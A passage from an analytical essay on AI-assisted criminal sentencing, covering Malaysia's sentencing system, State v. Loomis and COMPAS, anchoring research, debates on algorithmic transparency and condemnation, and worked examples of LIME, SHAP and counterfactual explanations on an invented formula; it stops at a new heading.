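The federal judiciary extended the system to peninsular Malaysia the following year. The Star's *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula* (2021) reported a statement from the Chief Registrar's office that the system would serve "only as a quick guide and reference" for judges and magistrates in the lower courts. Courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam began using it on 23 July 2021 for 20 offences, including assault, theft, drug possession and traffic violations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian Bar troubled over judges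 using AI for sentencing* (2021). The plan was to add another 30 offences from August and the remaining offences recorded in the courts' electronic case system between January and April 2022.

The system's recommendations in the peninsula still came from patterns in the Sabah and Sarawak cases, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. This weakens the consistency argument, because a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur who follows the system may make her sentences more consistent with those on Borneo but less consistent with those in the next courtroom. The reason given in Modili's case, that drug offences were especially common locally, also suggests that a figure from one area may not suit another.

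The Bar Council, which represents lawyers in the peninsula, complained that it had received no guidelines and had no chance to gather the views of criminal practitioners. It said judges ought to weigh aggravating and mitigating factors themselves, and worried that sentencing would become a technical exercise. Ismail also noted that the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for AI. In Sabah and Sarawak, by contrast, the courts consulted lawyers regularly when they introduced the system, according to Sanghvi and colleagues.

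The best-known figure on how judges responded comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, which found, according to Chandran, that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of cases. In some of the other cases they gave a lower sentence because of mitigating factors, and in some a higher one because they thought the suggested sentence was too weak a deterrent. This is some evidence against the fear that judges would simply obey the system. But it comes from an early pilot that covered two offences, and the figure reflects only whether the final sentence matched the recommendation. A magistrate who had independently reached ten months would be counted as following the system, while Modili's magistrate would be counted as departing from it even if the ten months on her screen led her to twelve.

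In later cases, too, courts sometimes imposed the recommended sentence and sometimes departed from it. In Public Prosecutor v. Adrian Kheung Peng Yin (2021), an assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. In Sukerdi bin Damit (2025), a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine appealed against a ten-month sentence, arguing in part that the ten months recommended by the AI was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the correct sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. In the passage the Blavatnik School of Government quotes, the court tests whether the reasons supported the sentence, but does not ask whether the magistrate reached ten months himself or took the figure from the AI and then found principles to fit it.

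As of July 2026, courts in several Malaysian states use these tools, and the government has described the original system to the United Nations as a non-binding guideline. Malaysia has no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the judges who use it. The government expects to introduce a general AI bill in the second half of 2026, but the published plans do not cover criminal procedure. There is little evidence on what magistrates think of the system. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) announces a research project to study their views.

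### State v. Loomis

Malaysian courts have not yet ruled on whether a judge may use a suggestion from a system whose workings are secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on that question in State v. Loomis (2016), although the suggestion there was a risk score, not a proposed term.

Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the remaining charges, but under Wisconsin practice the judge could still consider them. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge refused probation because of the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his record under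 supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not test the score's accuracy because the company treated its calculation as a trade secret. He also said he had a right to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS relied on data about groups. Finally, he objected that the tool took his sex into account.

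The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and criminal records behind them, so he could correct the inputs and argue that the scores were wrong. This would let a defendant correct a mistaken arrest record, but if he agrees that he was first arrested at 16, he still cannot tell whether the software gave that fact too much weight. On individual sentencing, the court accepted that Loomis might have had a good argument if the score had been the determinative factor. On sex, it said that including it made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

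The court did limit how a judge may use a COMPAS score. She may consider it when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and what conditions to impose. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long. It is hard to see how a judge could keep the permitted uses separate from the forbidden ones. If a high score helps persuade her that a man cannot safely be supervised in the community, she has nearly decided to send him to prison.

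In Wisconsin, any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings. They repeat a caution from Northpointe, the company behind the tool, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals. They also state that Northpointe keeps secret how it weighs the factors, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high. The remaining warnings are that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, without a completed validation study for Wisconsin, and that it was not developed for sentencing. A careful judge would trust the score less after reading these warnings, but she would not know whether it was too high or too low, so she could not correct it.

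Finally, the judge must explain the factors other than the score that independently support her sentence. In effect, this requires her to take the third or fourth course, either writing independent reasons for a result the score suggested or using the score as a check. Loomis's judge said at a hearing after the conviction that he had used the COMPAS score as a check, to corroborate his findings, and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

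A judge who says a score was "not determinative" may mean only that he had other sufficient grounds for the sentence. A higher court can check this by looking for those grounds in the record, and in Loomis's case they were there. He may instead mean that the score made no difference, which cannot be checked from the record. The judge would have to compare the sentence he gave with the one he would have given had he never seen the score. He can sincerely report what he believes about that, but he has no special way of knowing whether he is right. The Wisconsin court tested for the first meaning, so its test does not protect a defendant whose score added a year to his sentence if other grounds could also justify the longer sentence.

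Two justices had doubts about how the ruling would work. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This makes the rule clearer but no easier to enforce. Justice Abrahamson wanted trial judges to address the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused the developer's request to file a brief.

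In State v. Horcasitas, on 30 September 2026, an Arizona appellate court vacated a sentence although nobody could determine exactly what effect an AI-made video had had on it. The family of a man killed in a road-rage shooting had played the video, in which his likeness addressed the court, at the sentencing hearing. The ruling shows that a court can set a sentence aside without first proving how much an improper influence changed it. It does not establish how a judge should handle a sentencing suggestion such as a risk score, because the video proposed no term and estimated no risk.

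### What a number does to a judge's reasons

The requirement of independent reasons assumes that a judge can reason independently of a number she has seen. Research on anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later numerical judgments toward it, gives reason to doubt that she can.

The best-known experiments are by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). They gave German legal professionals, not all of them judges, written case materials and asked what sentence they would impose. In the first experiment, participants imagined a journalist calling to ask whether the sentence in a rape case would be above or below a certain figure. When the figure was three years, they gave an average sentence of about 33 months, and when it was one year, about 25 months. In the second, a shoplifting case, participants read a prosecutor's demand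 of either nine or three months and learned that the experimenters had picked the number at random. The average sentence was about six months after the higher demand and four months after the lower one.

In the third experiment, participants rolled a pair of dice and treated the total as the prosecutor's demand in months. The dice were loaded to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled three. Experienced participants showed the effect too.

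Across the three experiments, the sentences moved by roughly a third to two fifths of the difference between the numbers. At that rate, a screen showing 30 months instead of 24 would add two months or a little more to the robber's sentence. This is only an illustration, because the studies were small and used invented cases, with no defendant present and no prospect of appeal. Participants also had to compare their sentence explicitly with the number, which probably strengthens the effect. But *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski et al., 2021) combined the results of many experiments and found a clear average effect of anchors on legal judgments, though its size varied a good deal between studies.

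A fourth experiment by Englich and colleagues matters most for a judge who adopts a suggestion and then writes her own reasons. Participants thought of incriminating arguments more readily after seeing a high demand than after seeing a low one. If the same happens in court, a suggestion of 30 months would make the judge think of the knife and the record, whereas 12 months would make her think of the robber's remorse and his disabled sister. She would then sincerely write down the considerations that seem weightiest to her. Her reasons may be good ones, but the number would have influenced which ones she thought of. So even if her remarks give independent reasons for the sentence, an appeal court can't treat them as evidence that she reached it independently.

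The suggestion's influence does not necessarily make her sentence worse. The experimenters chose anchors that carried no information, but a suggestion based on several thousand comparable robberies carries some, and a judge whose instincts are unusually harsh might do well to move towards it. She cannot know how far to move, though, unless she knows what the suggestion is based on. General warnings like Wisconsin's are unlikely to be enough, because participants in the second experiment moved towards their number even though they knew it was worthless.

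Requiring the judge to record a provisional sentence with reasons before the software displays its figure offers better protection. The figure then cannot have influenced that sentence or those reasons, and a reviewing court can see any later change. This is not the usual procedure. A COMPAS score reaches the judge in the pre-sentence report, before the hearing. The Malaysian system produces its recommendation after both sides' submissions but before the sentence, and the published accounts describe no requirement that the magistrate record a provisional sentence first.

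### Why following the number is safer for the judge

A judge might notice that a risk score is influencing her and still have practical reasons to follow it. The argument known as the interpreter's trap starts from the fact that she is formally free to interpret the score as she thinks fit, but the institution around her makes one interpretation much safer for her than the other. Suppose that COMPAS rates a man high risk and she sends him to prison. If he would never have reoffended, nobody will find out. If she gives him probation and he attacks someone, the high score will be in the file, and a journalist or an election opponent will ask why she disregarded it. She could answer if she knew, for example, that the score came mostly from his age and that something about his life made his age misleading, but she cannot say what was wrong with a score she cannot explain.

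Rank can add to the pressure to accept a recommendation. Ismail told Chandran that the Malaysian system "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its recommendation without question. He thought many lawyers would not challenge the result. In February 2020, the magistrate was using a system that her Chief Judge had helped to launch, while he sat in the courtroom.

The judge still departed from the recommendation, imposing a harsher sentence. The pressure to follow the software is much weaker when a judge wants to be harsher than it suggests, because she seldom faces a scandal for doing so. A low score therefore protects a defendant less than a high score protects the judge. The Khazanah figure implies that two thirds of the early Malaysian sentences differed from the recommendation, and field studies of American risk scores also find frequent departures, so the argument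 does not show that judges always follow the number. It is more convincing as an account of which departures a judge will find risky, namely lenient ones in cases where a later crime would make the news.

Rules about when judges must give reasons can add to the pressure to follow a suggestion they cannot explain. The philosopher Vincent Chiao, whose proposal for algorithmic sentencing Mohd Nizam adapts for New Zealand, would let judges depart from the suggested sentence in unusual cases but require them to explain what makes the case unusual. He intends this to keep judges from approving suggestions automatically. Yet a judge with many cases to hear would have extra work only when she disagreed with the system. Chiao would also have the system learn from departures, so a judge who accepted a suggestion to save time would reinforce the old pattern for the next defendant. Wisconsin's rule is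 better in this respect because the judge must give independent reasons whether or not she follows the score. But if she releases a man against the score and he commits another crime, she still has to explain why she did not follow it.

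## Whether human judges explain themselves any better

A judge who works without software may not know, or may not tell the court, why she chose a sentence, although the worry about unexplained suggestions assumes that she does both. In the dice experiments, participants who rolled a higher number gave longer sentences, but they would be unlikely to cite the dice as a reason. A judge might likewise settle on 30 months partly because the robber smirked at a witness, without noticing that this affected her, and then write two sound paragraphs about the weapon and the record. This raises the question of why courts that accept such reasons from people should demand more from a computer.

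### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They support some kind of right to an explanation but oppose the idea that an explanation ought to expose a system's inner workings. Judges are not asked to describe what happened in their brains when they made a decision. One of the paper's targets is a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which said that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could explain them fully.

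One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. A judge who has decided what would be fair may also search the precedents afterwards for support. A sentencing judge can say which factors weighed most with her, but the process that gave them those weights stays hidden. Appeals correct only part of this, since higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's discretionary decisions or her view of a witness's honesty.

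Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what kind of explanation would be enough. One can explain behaviour physically, by what a thing is made of; by its design, meaning how its parts work together; or by beliefs and aims, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends can understand why without knowing about her neurons. Judges explain their decisions by beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues think software should have to meet the same standard and no higher one. They would accept a list of how strongly each factor raised or lowered the result, which they compare to a judge's remarks on sentence.

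Comparing the machine's list of factors with a judge's remarks makes the list look better than it is. The list might show that the robber's record and weapon raised his sentence a good deal and that his plea lowered it a little. A judge's remarks would also explain why the plea deserved only a small reduction, and if they didn't, an appeal court would want to know why. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that the reasons people give for decisions are meant to justify action, and a factor's influence on an output does not justify that output. Their argument is much stronger as a criticism of people who want to see inside the machine than as a case for treating its list of factors as reasons.

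### Replies to the argument

Zerilli and colleagues allow that regulators could hold software to a higher standard if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They see no similar case for a higher standard of transparency, because they knew of nobody who had argued that software could be more transparent than a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) make that argument in *Algorithmic and human decision making*.

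The main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. In Dennett's intentional terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This description is accurate, but it would not help an engineer prevent the next crash, because the fault was in the design.

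The same thing can happen in sentencing. Suppose a clerk has entered one of the robber's two convictions twice. The formula now counts three, and the suggested sentence rises from 30 months to 37. The explanation "his record raised the term" would still be true, and nobody reading it would notice the mistake.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can also help explain human behavior. If a neurological disorder makes a patient swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any wish to insult. But scientists usually cannot trace a person's beliefs and intentions to the wiring of the brain, whereas they can often examine how an algorithm works. People also choose how to build algorithms and can change them, so they bear more responsibility for the results. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the double standard is justified as a default, which other considerations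 may override.

This argument depends on what is feasible, so it is strongest against secrecy. The owner of a points table or a weighted sum could easily publish it. The argument is weaker against a large neural network, because most readers could not interpret its settings. It also leaves open who should inspect the system, and an independent expert might find the duplicated conviction more reliably than the judge or the defendant.

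In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes demands for more transparency mistaken. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so they could discriminate in ways that nobody knows to look for. A court system may know to watch for judges who are harsh on young men from a particular neighbourhood, but it would be less likely to check whether a program adds months only to the sentences of unmarried men in certain jobs.

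Some of Hill's argument rests on the fear that AI might destroy humanity, which has little bearing on a sentencing formula. The part about discrimination is relevant, but he presents no measurements showing that hidden machine processes vary more in practice than human ones. The American asylum judges' admission rates differed widely. Hill's point also applies better to frequently retrained systems than to a risk score whose weights stay the same for years.

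### Which purposes require opening the software

In the double-standard argument, transparency is a single property that judges and algorithms each have to some degree. Ryberg (2022), in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, complains that writers on sentencing keep calling opacity a problem without working out exactly what the problem is. He draws on the traditional reasons for wanting judges to explain themselves, and concludes that valuing judges' explanations doesn't commit someone to any particular view about the transparency of algorithms. He still thinks there are strong reasons for transparency, but says the subject lacks empirical research.

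His claim is easier to assess one purpose at a time. Only the judge can show the robber that the court considered his remorse and his disabled sister, and she can do so even if the software's workings stay hidden.

An appeal court can tell from the judge's remarks that she misread the guideline or forgot the plea, but it may not be able to see the effect of the duplicated conviction. She could correctly say that the robber has two convictions and still pass a sentence of 37 months because that was the figure on her screen. To find out what went wrong, someone has to check the software's inputs and, if those are correct, its weights. But if she had recorded her sentence and reasons before looking at the screen, and kept to them, the error would have done no harm and the appeal court would not need to examine the software.

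Reasons are also supposed to restrain arbitrary power, but a judge's reasons do not restrain the software's supplier. Someone independent of the supplier has to see the software's weights to do that, though not every defendant needs to see them. People also hope that having to write reasons will make a judge think harder. This does not require the software to be open, and depends more on whether she writes her reasons before or after she sees the software's figure.

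Whether openness would increase public confidence is an empirical question, and the shortage of research that Ryberg mentions makes it hard to answer. People might trust a court more for publishing its formula, or less once they learned that the formula ignores remorse.

Ryberg is therefore right that the value of judicial reasons does not settle whether sentencing software may be secret. Secrecy is a fairly minor concern if reasons matter mainly because they answer defendants' arguments, as long as the judge gives those answers. It is more serious if reasons are meant to expose errors, unless the judge has kept the software's suggestion from influencing her. The case for disclosing how the software works gets stronger as its influence on the sentence grows.

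### Thomsen's case for automated sentencing

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, considers the extreme case, in which software ordinarily determines the sentence. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and judges would still supply facts that call for judgment, such as whether there are mitigating circumstances, but the program would weigh the facts.

He argues that a properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, because people are bad at weighing many factors at once. They fall back on mental shortcuts and rationalise the answer later. A program can combine any number of factors, including ones that interact, as record and weapon do in the robbery formula. He adds that there is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, so courts ought to use the program unless other considerations count against it.

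Thomsen would nevertheless reject the robbery formula, because its weights come from past sentences. He believes that courts punish too harshly, often dramatically so, and that a program trained on their decisions would only repeat the injustice more efficiently. Training only on the just sentences would not help either, because anyone able to pick them out would already have the theory that the training was supposed to produce. He wants experts to write a theory of just sentencing into the program by hand.

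He thinks the transparency objection then fails. The state could publish this program, as it publishes guidelines. Any complexity in the program would come from the theory of just sentencing, and a judge applying the same theory would face the same difficulty. Anyone with the expertise could also verify that the program had applied the whole theory and nothing else, which nobody can verify about a judge.

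This is a good defence of the program Thomsen describes, but it does not apply to COMPAS, whose weights are secret, or to the Malaysian system, which was confidential and trained on past sentences. Even with Thomsen's program, verification would not cover what the judge typed in. If she entered "no mitigating circumstances" for the man with the disabled sister, she would already have decided the point that mattered most to him, and he would need her reasons for it.

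The claim that a program would come closer to the just sentence also depends on there being one. Thomsen replies that sceptics who deny that ethics has right answers cannot morally object to using the program, because on their view using it cannot be morally wrong. For people who think there are right answers but disagree about which theory of punishment gives them, he suggests estimating how likely each theory is to be true, rating how good or bad each possible sentence would be under each theory, and choosing the sentence with the best total when the ratings are weighted by those probabilities.

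In Thomsen's illustration, a theory with a 45% chance of being true recommends 30 days in prison, one with a 30% chance recommends 180 days, and one with a 25% chance recommends 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days. Thomsen says this calculation assumes that, under every theory, the badness of a departure from the recommended sentence is proportional to its size. But under that assumption 135 days is a better choice than 101, because the expected departure is about 61 days rather than 64. The average is the best choice if the badness of a departure grows with the square of its size.

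Thomsen adds that many theories regard too much punishment as worse than too little. If each of the three counted an extra day as twice as bad as a missing one, the best sentence would fall to 30 days. So people who agree about the probabilities could still program sentences of 30, 101 or 135 days, depending on how they measure how bad a mistake is. He offers the method only as a promising illustration and admits that it faces theoretical challenges. Until someone settles how to measure mistakes, it is hard to say what the program is supposed to approximate.

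There may also be a range of just sentences. If anything from 27 to 33 months would be just for the robber, a program that always gives 30 is no closer to justice than a judge who gives 28, though it is more consistent. Thomsen argues that a program would do better than judges, but he relies on general findings about human judgment rather than a comparison of actual sentences. He also doubts that governments would build the right program. Politicians who win votes by promising harsh punishment would influence its design, and judges could no longer soften the results. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in principle but that societies may be obliged not to try it.

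### Existing practice or an ideal

Chiao, whose proposal for algorithmic sentencing requires judges to explain departures, sets a lower standard. In a chapter of *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 collection edited by Ryberg and Julian Roberts, he argues that computers should be compared with existing practice, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a reply in the same volume, accepts that gradual improvements can be worthwhile but objects that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach. It proposes asking instead whether human or machine judges are better able to make legitimate decisions.

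The objection holds for some changes but not others. Tasioulas describes the work of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein on "noise", their term for unwanted variation in judgments. One kind comes from irrelevant influences on a judge on a particular day, such as her football team's defeat. No one needs a theory of punishment to know that removing such influences would be an improvement. But suppose the software removes them and also gives longer terms to young offenders because they reoffend more often. Whether sentencing has improved overall now depends on how to weigh public protection against young offenders' reduced blame, and comparing the new sentences with the old ones won't settle that. Legitimacy is also a contested ideal, so using it as the test would replace this disagreement with one about legitimacy.

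Chiao's comparison also has to include everything existing practice offers. A judge's mind may be as hard to inspect as a neural network, but a defendant today still gets a hearing, stated reasons and some chance of appeal.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

In *Justice by Algorithm*, Taylor (2023) asks whether anything is lost when software decides sentences, if those sentences are no worse. In Taylor's example, Judge Judy considers each case and decides for herself. Judge Joe always follows ProTRACTOR, an imaginary program that is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Taylor thinks something is missing from Joe's courtroom even if the sentences are identical.

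Taylor thinks Joe's sentences lack condemnation. By passing a sentence, a judge can tell the offender and the victim how wrong the crime was, and so assure the victim that the community takes her rights seriously. When Judy gives one robber twice as long as another, she expresses her view that the first robbery was worse. Joe has formed no such view. He is responsible for his policy of following the program, but Taylor argues that the individual sentences are not attributable to him, so he cannot condemn anyone by passing them.

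Taylor thinks it would be enough for condemnation if judges understood the program's recommendations and decided for themselves whether to accept them, but he doubts that they could reliably do so. He bases his alternative on debates about autonomous weapons, where many people want "meaningful human control" but allow that designers as well as commanders might exercise it. He argues that in sentencing it matters which humans have control, because a private company has no standing to condemn someone on the community's behalf. He therefore proposes "meaningful public control", which requires people entitled to act for the political community to be responsible for each sentence. A public agency that designed the program could meet this requirement. A company could too, but only under strict public specifications. If the program learned its own rules, there might be nobody responsible unless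 its designers could explain how it worked.

Ryberg replied in 2024 that Taylor had not shown why the sentencing process needs to condemn anyone. The conviction or the punishment may already do that. If two years in prison expresses the condemnation an offender deserves, imposing the two years seems enough. Someone who values condemnation for its good effects would need evidence that the process of choosing the sentence adds to those effects, and Taylor gives none.

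Ryberg also denies that Joe fails to condemn. Joe knows what the offender did, can disapprove of it, and can say so in the same words as Judy. In some countries, judges impose fixed fines for shoplifting, and in parts of the United States they apply three-strikes laws that many of them oppose. Ryberg finds it hard to believe that these judges are not really condemning anyone. He compares them to a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated, while an algorithm calculates the compensation. In his view, the apology would still be genuine, even if a private firm had developed the algorithm.

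The fixed fines are a good answer to the claim that a judge must reach the sentence by her own reasoning, but they do not refute the principle of public control, because a legislature chose the amount. The analogy with an apology is weaker than it looks, since an apology and a sum of money are fairly separate, whereas the length of a sentence is supposed to show how serious the crime was. Even with money, a victim who received half as much as another under the algorithm would want to know why, and the president could hardly refuse to explain on the grounds that the calculation was the firm's business.

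Taylor still needs to show that condemnation in the sentencing process achieves something that the conviction and the punishment do not. Ryberg needs to show that Joe's words express a view about how serious the crime was even though Joe has no view about why the program chose 30 months over 20. Tasioulas offers a possible defense of Taylor that doesn't rely on condemnation. He argues that how people reach a decision can matter apart from its quality. Someone choosing a life partner, for example, has reason to make the choice herself even if a benevolent parent would choose better. But a judge is choosing for someone else, so a defendant might reasonably prefer a better sentence from a program to a worse one from a judge.

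### Holding a judge to her reasons

Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can dismiss or disgrace an algorithm for its mistakes. They answer that people need the threat of such consequences only because their motives can lead them to decide badly, and a machine has no motives to correct. Even if they are right about incentives, holding a judge to account also lets other people challenge and correct her reasoning.

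Suppose the judge says in court that the robber's old shoplifting convictions added almost nothing to his sentence. Her real reason for leniency may have been that he reminded her of her brother, but she has still taken a public position, and others can hold her to it without knowing what went on in her head. A lawyer who thinks she has misunderstood the record can ask her to clarify before the hearing ends. On appeal, a higher court can decide whether such convictions should count for more, and reverse her if she was wrong. When another robber with old shoplifting convictions comes before her next month, his lawyer can remind her of what she said. She then has to treat him the same way, explain what makes his case different, or admit that she has changed her mind.

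The protection is far from complete, because appeals are limited, lawyers do not always know what a judge said in earlier cases, and a resourceful judge can usually find some difference between two robberies. A published formula would treat the two men more consistently than she does. But it would keep treating old shoplifting convictions like any others, however good the lawyer's argument, until someone with authority changed it. If the formula is secret, an appeal court can reduce the first man's sentence without anyone learning why the software suggested it, and the software will still show the second man's judge the same figure.

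## Post-hoc explanations: how they work and where they fail

A software supplier can explain a suggested sentence to a judge without showing her the formula behind it. A second program varies the facts of the case, records how the suggested term changes, and turns the results into a short account, such as "his record raised the term by 11 months". This is called a post-hoc explanation because a separate method produces it after the software has made its suggestion. It suits suppliers who want to protect a trade secret and developers whose models are so complex that a judge would learn nothing from seeing them.

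The best-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) and counterfactual explanations (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018). All of them can give a local explanation, which accounts for one output. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) argues that the law calls for local or global explanations depending on the rights and interests at stake. A robber contesting his 30-month sentence needs at least a local explanation, while a lawyer who suspects that the software is too harsh on young offenders generally needs a global one.

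The invented robbery formula is a good test for these methods, because anyone can compare the explanations with the formula itself:

**suggested months = 12 + 4p + 10w − 6g + 3pw**

The robber has two previous convictions (p = 2), showed a weapon (w = 1) and pleaded guilty (g = 1), so the software suggests 30 months. Suppose the judge sees this figure and a post-hoc explanation, but not the formula.

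### A local linear approximation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any model, because it only needs to feed in cases and read the outputs. It generates variants of the real case, runs the software on each one, and gives more weight to those closer to the real case. It then fits a simple formula to reproduce the software's outputs for those variants as closely as possible.

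Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, criticise the method but set out its mathematics clearly. In slightly adapted notation, LIME chooses the simple model h that minimises

**L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h)**

Here f is the software, L measures how badly h matches it near the real case x, and Ω is a penalty for making h complicated. If h is a weighted sum and the mismatch is a squared error, then

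**L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − h(z)]²**

where the sum runs over the variants z, and πₓ(z) is the weight that each one gets for its closeness to x.

A weighted sum can be fitted to twelve variants of the robbery, with one, two or three previous convictions, with or without a weapon, and with or without a guilty plea. If all twelve count equally, the best weighted sum is 9 + 5.5p + 16w − 6g. For the robber, this gives 9 + 11 + 16 − 6 = 30 months, which is exactly right, but it is off by 1.5 months for the eight variants with one or three convictions.

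The judge would read that each previous conviction adds five and a half months, but in the real formula it adds four months if the robber had no weapon and seven if he had one. LIME averaged the two because half the variants involved a weapon. The developer could reasonably reply that a robbery without a weapon is not very similar to this one, and give the variants with a weapon nine times the weight of the others. The best weighted sum is then 6.6 + 6.7p + 16w − 6g. It still gives 30 months for the robber, but now each conviction adds 6.7 months.

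A post-hoc explanation can change even when the software and the defendant stay the same, because it depends on how closeness, mismatch and complexity are measured and which models count as simple enough to understand. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics alone cannot settle these questions. Someone has to choose, and a judge who receives only the finished explanation will not know that there was a choice.

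### Shapley values

In the early 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP applies his idea to a model's output, treating the features of the case as the players. Each feature's share is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

The method needs a starting point. Suppose it is a first offender who showed no weapon and did not plead guilty, for whom the software suggests 12 months. The robber's figure is 18 months higher. To divide up the 18 months, change the reference person into the robber one feature at a time and note how the suggestion moves at each step:

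| Order of the changes | Record | Weapon | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| record, weapon, plea | +8 | +16 | −6 |
| record, plea, weapon | +8 | +16 | −6 |
| weapon, record, plea | +14 | +10 | −6 |
| weapon, plea, record | +14 | +10 | −6 |
| plea, record, weapon | +8 | +16 | −6 |
| plea, weapon, record | +14 | +10 | −6 |
| **Average** | **+11** | **+13** | **−6** |

The record adds eight months if it is counted before the weapon and 14 if it is counted after, because the formula adds six months (3 × 2 × 1) for the combination of the two, and whichever is counted second gets all six. Averaging the two orders gives each factor three of those months. The shares add up to exactly 18 months, which makes them look like separate amounts that each factor added on its own.

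The general formula for the share of feature i, when there are n features, is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the software's output when the features in S have the robber's values and the rest have the reference person's. For the robber's record, the sum is ⅓ × 8 + ⅙ × 14 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅓ × 14, which again equals 11.

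With three features, there are only eight sets to try. Rudin and colleagues count 137 variables in COMPAS, which would make more than 10⁴¹ sets. Unless a model's structure allows a shortcut, a program can only sample some of the sets and estimate each feature's share.

The months assigned to each factor depend on the reference person. Suppose the defendant is compared with a robber who has one previous conviction, showed no weapon and pleaded guilty. The software suggests 10 months for that robber, which leaves a difference of 20 months to divide among the factors. The defendant's extra conviction adds four months if it is counted before the weapon and seven if it is counted after, an average of 5.5. The weapon adds 13 months if it is counted before the extra conviction and 16 if it is counted after, an average of 14.5. The plea adds nothing, because both men pleaded guilty.

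That zero could easily mislead a defence lawyer, who might see "guilty plea: 0" on a printout and think the software had given her client no credit for his plea, although it took six months off. In practice, SHAP usually compares a case with the average over many people, and someone has to decide which people. Comparing the case with all defendants, all robbers or all robbers in one city could give three different sets of shares.

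### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, write this as

**minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′**

Here x is the real case, x′ is an altered case, y′ is the output someone is asking about, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The method searches for the nearest case that would have produced y′. A good counterfactual changes only a few features, each by a small amount, because people find such counterfactuals easiest to understand.

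Yacoby and colleagues produced counterfactuals for the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool with so few factors that a computer could check every combination. They kept the combinations that were consistent, differed from the real defendant in a single respect and led to a different recommendation. They hoped that a judge who learned that a "high risk" label depended on one old felony conviction might ask what the conviction was for. They also hoped that a judge might trust the tool less if tiny changes moved its recommendation up and down. None of the eight judges in their experiment changed a decision because of the counterfactuals.

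We can measure how far an altered case is from the robber's by adding up the changes in p, w and g. His lawyer asks what would have brought the suggestion down to two years or less. One fewer conviction would have done so (23 months), and so would the absence of a weapon (14 months). Both altered cases are at a distance of one, so they tie. A developer could break the tie by treating one conviction as a small change, since some offenders have dozens, and showing a weapon as a large one, since it is the most that feature can change. The explanation would then include only the change to his record, though a different scale could make it include only the weapon.

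The answer also depends on the exact wording of the question. If the lawyer asks for the nearest case with a suggested sentence of exactly 16 months, the answer is a robber with no previous convictions. If she asks for 16 months or less, the answer is a robber without a weapon, because removing the weapon is a smaller change than removing two convictions.

Many counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of telling someone to get rid of his criminal record. A loan applicant may be able to raise her income and apply again, but the robber cannot undo the robbery, though he might still have a choice about his plea. In Malaysia, where defendants have heard the system's suggestion before confirming their pleas, a counterfactual about the plea could pressure a man who has a defence to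 plead guilty.

### Which figure a judge could cite

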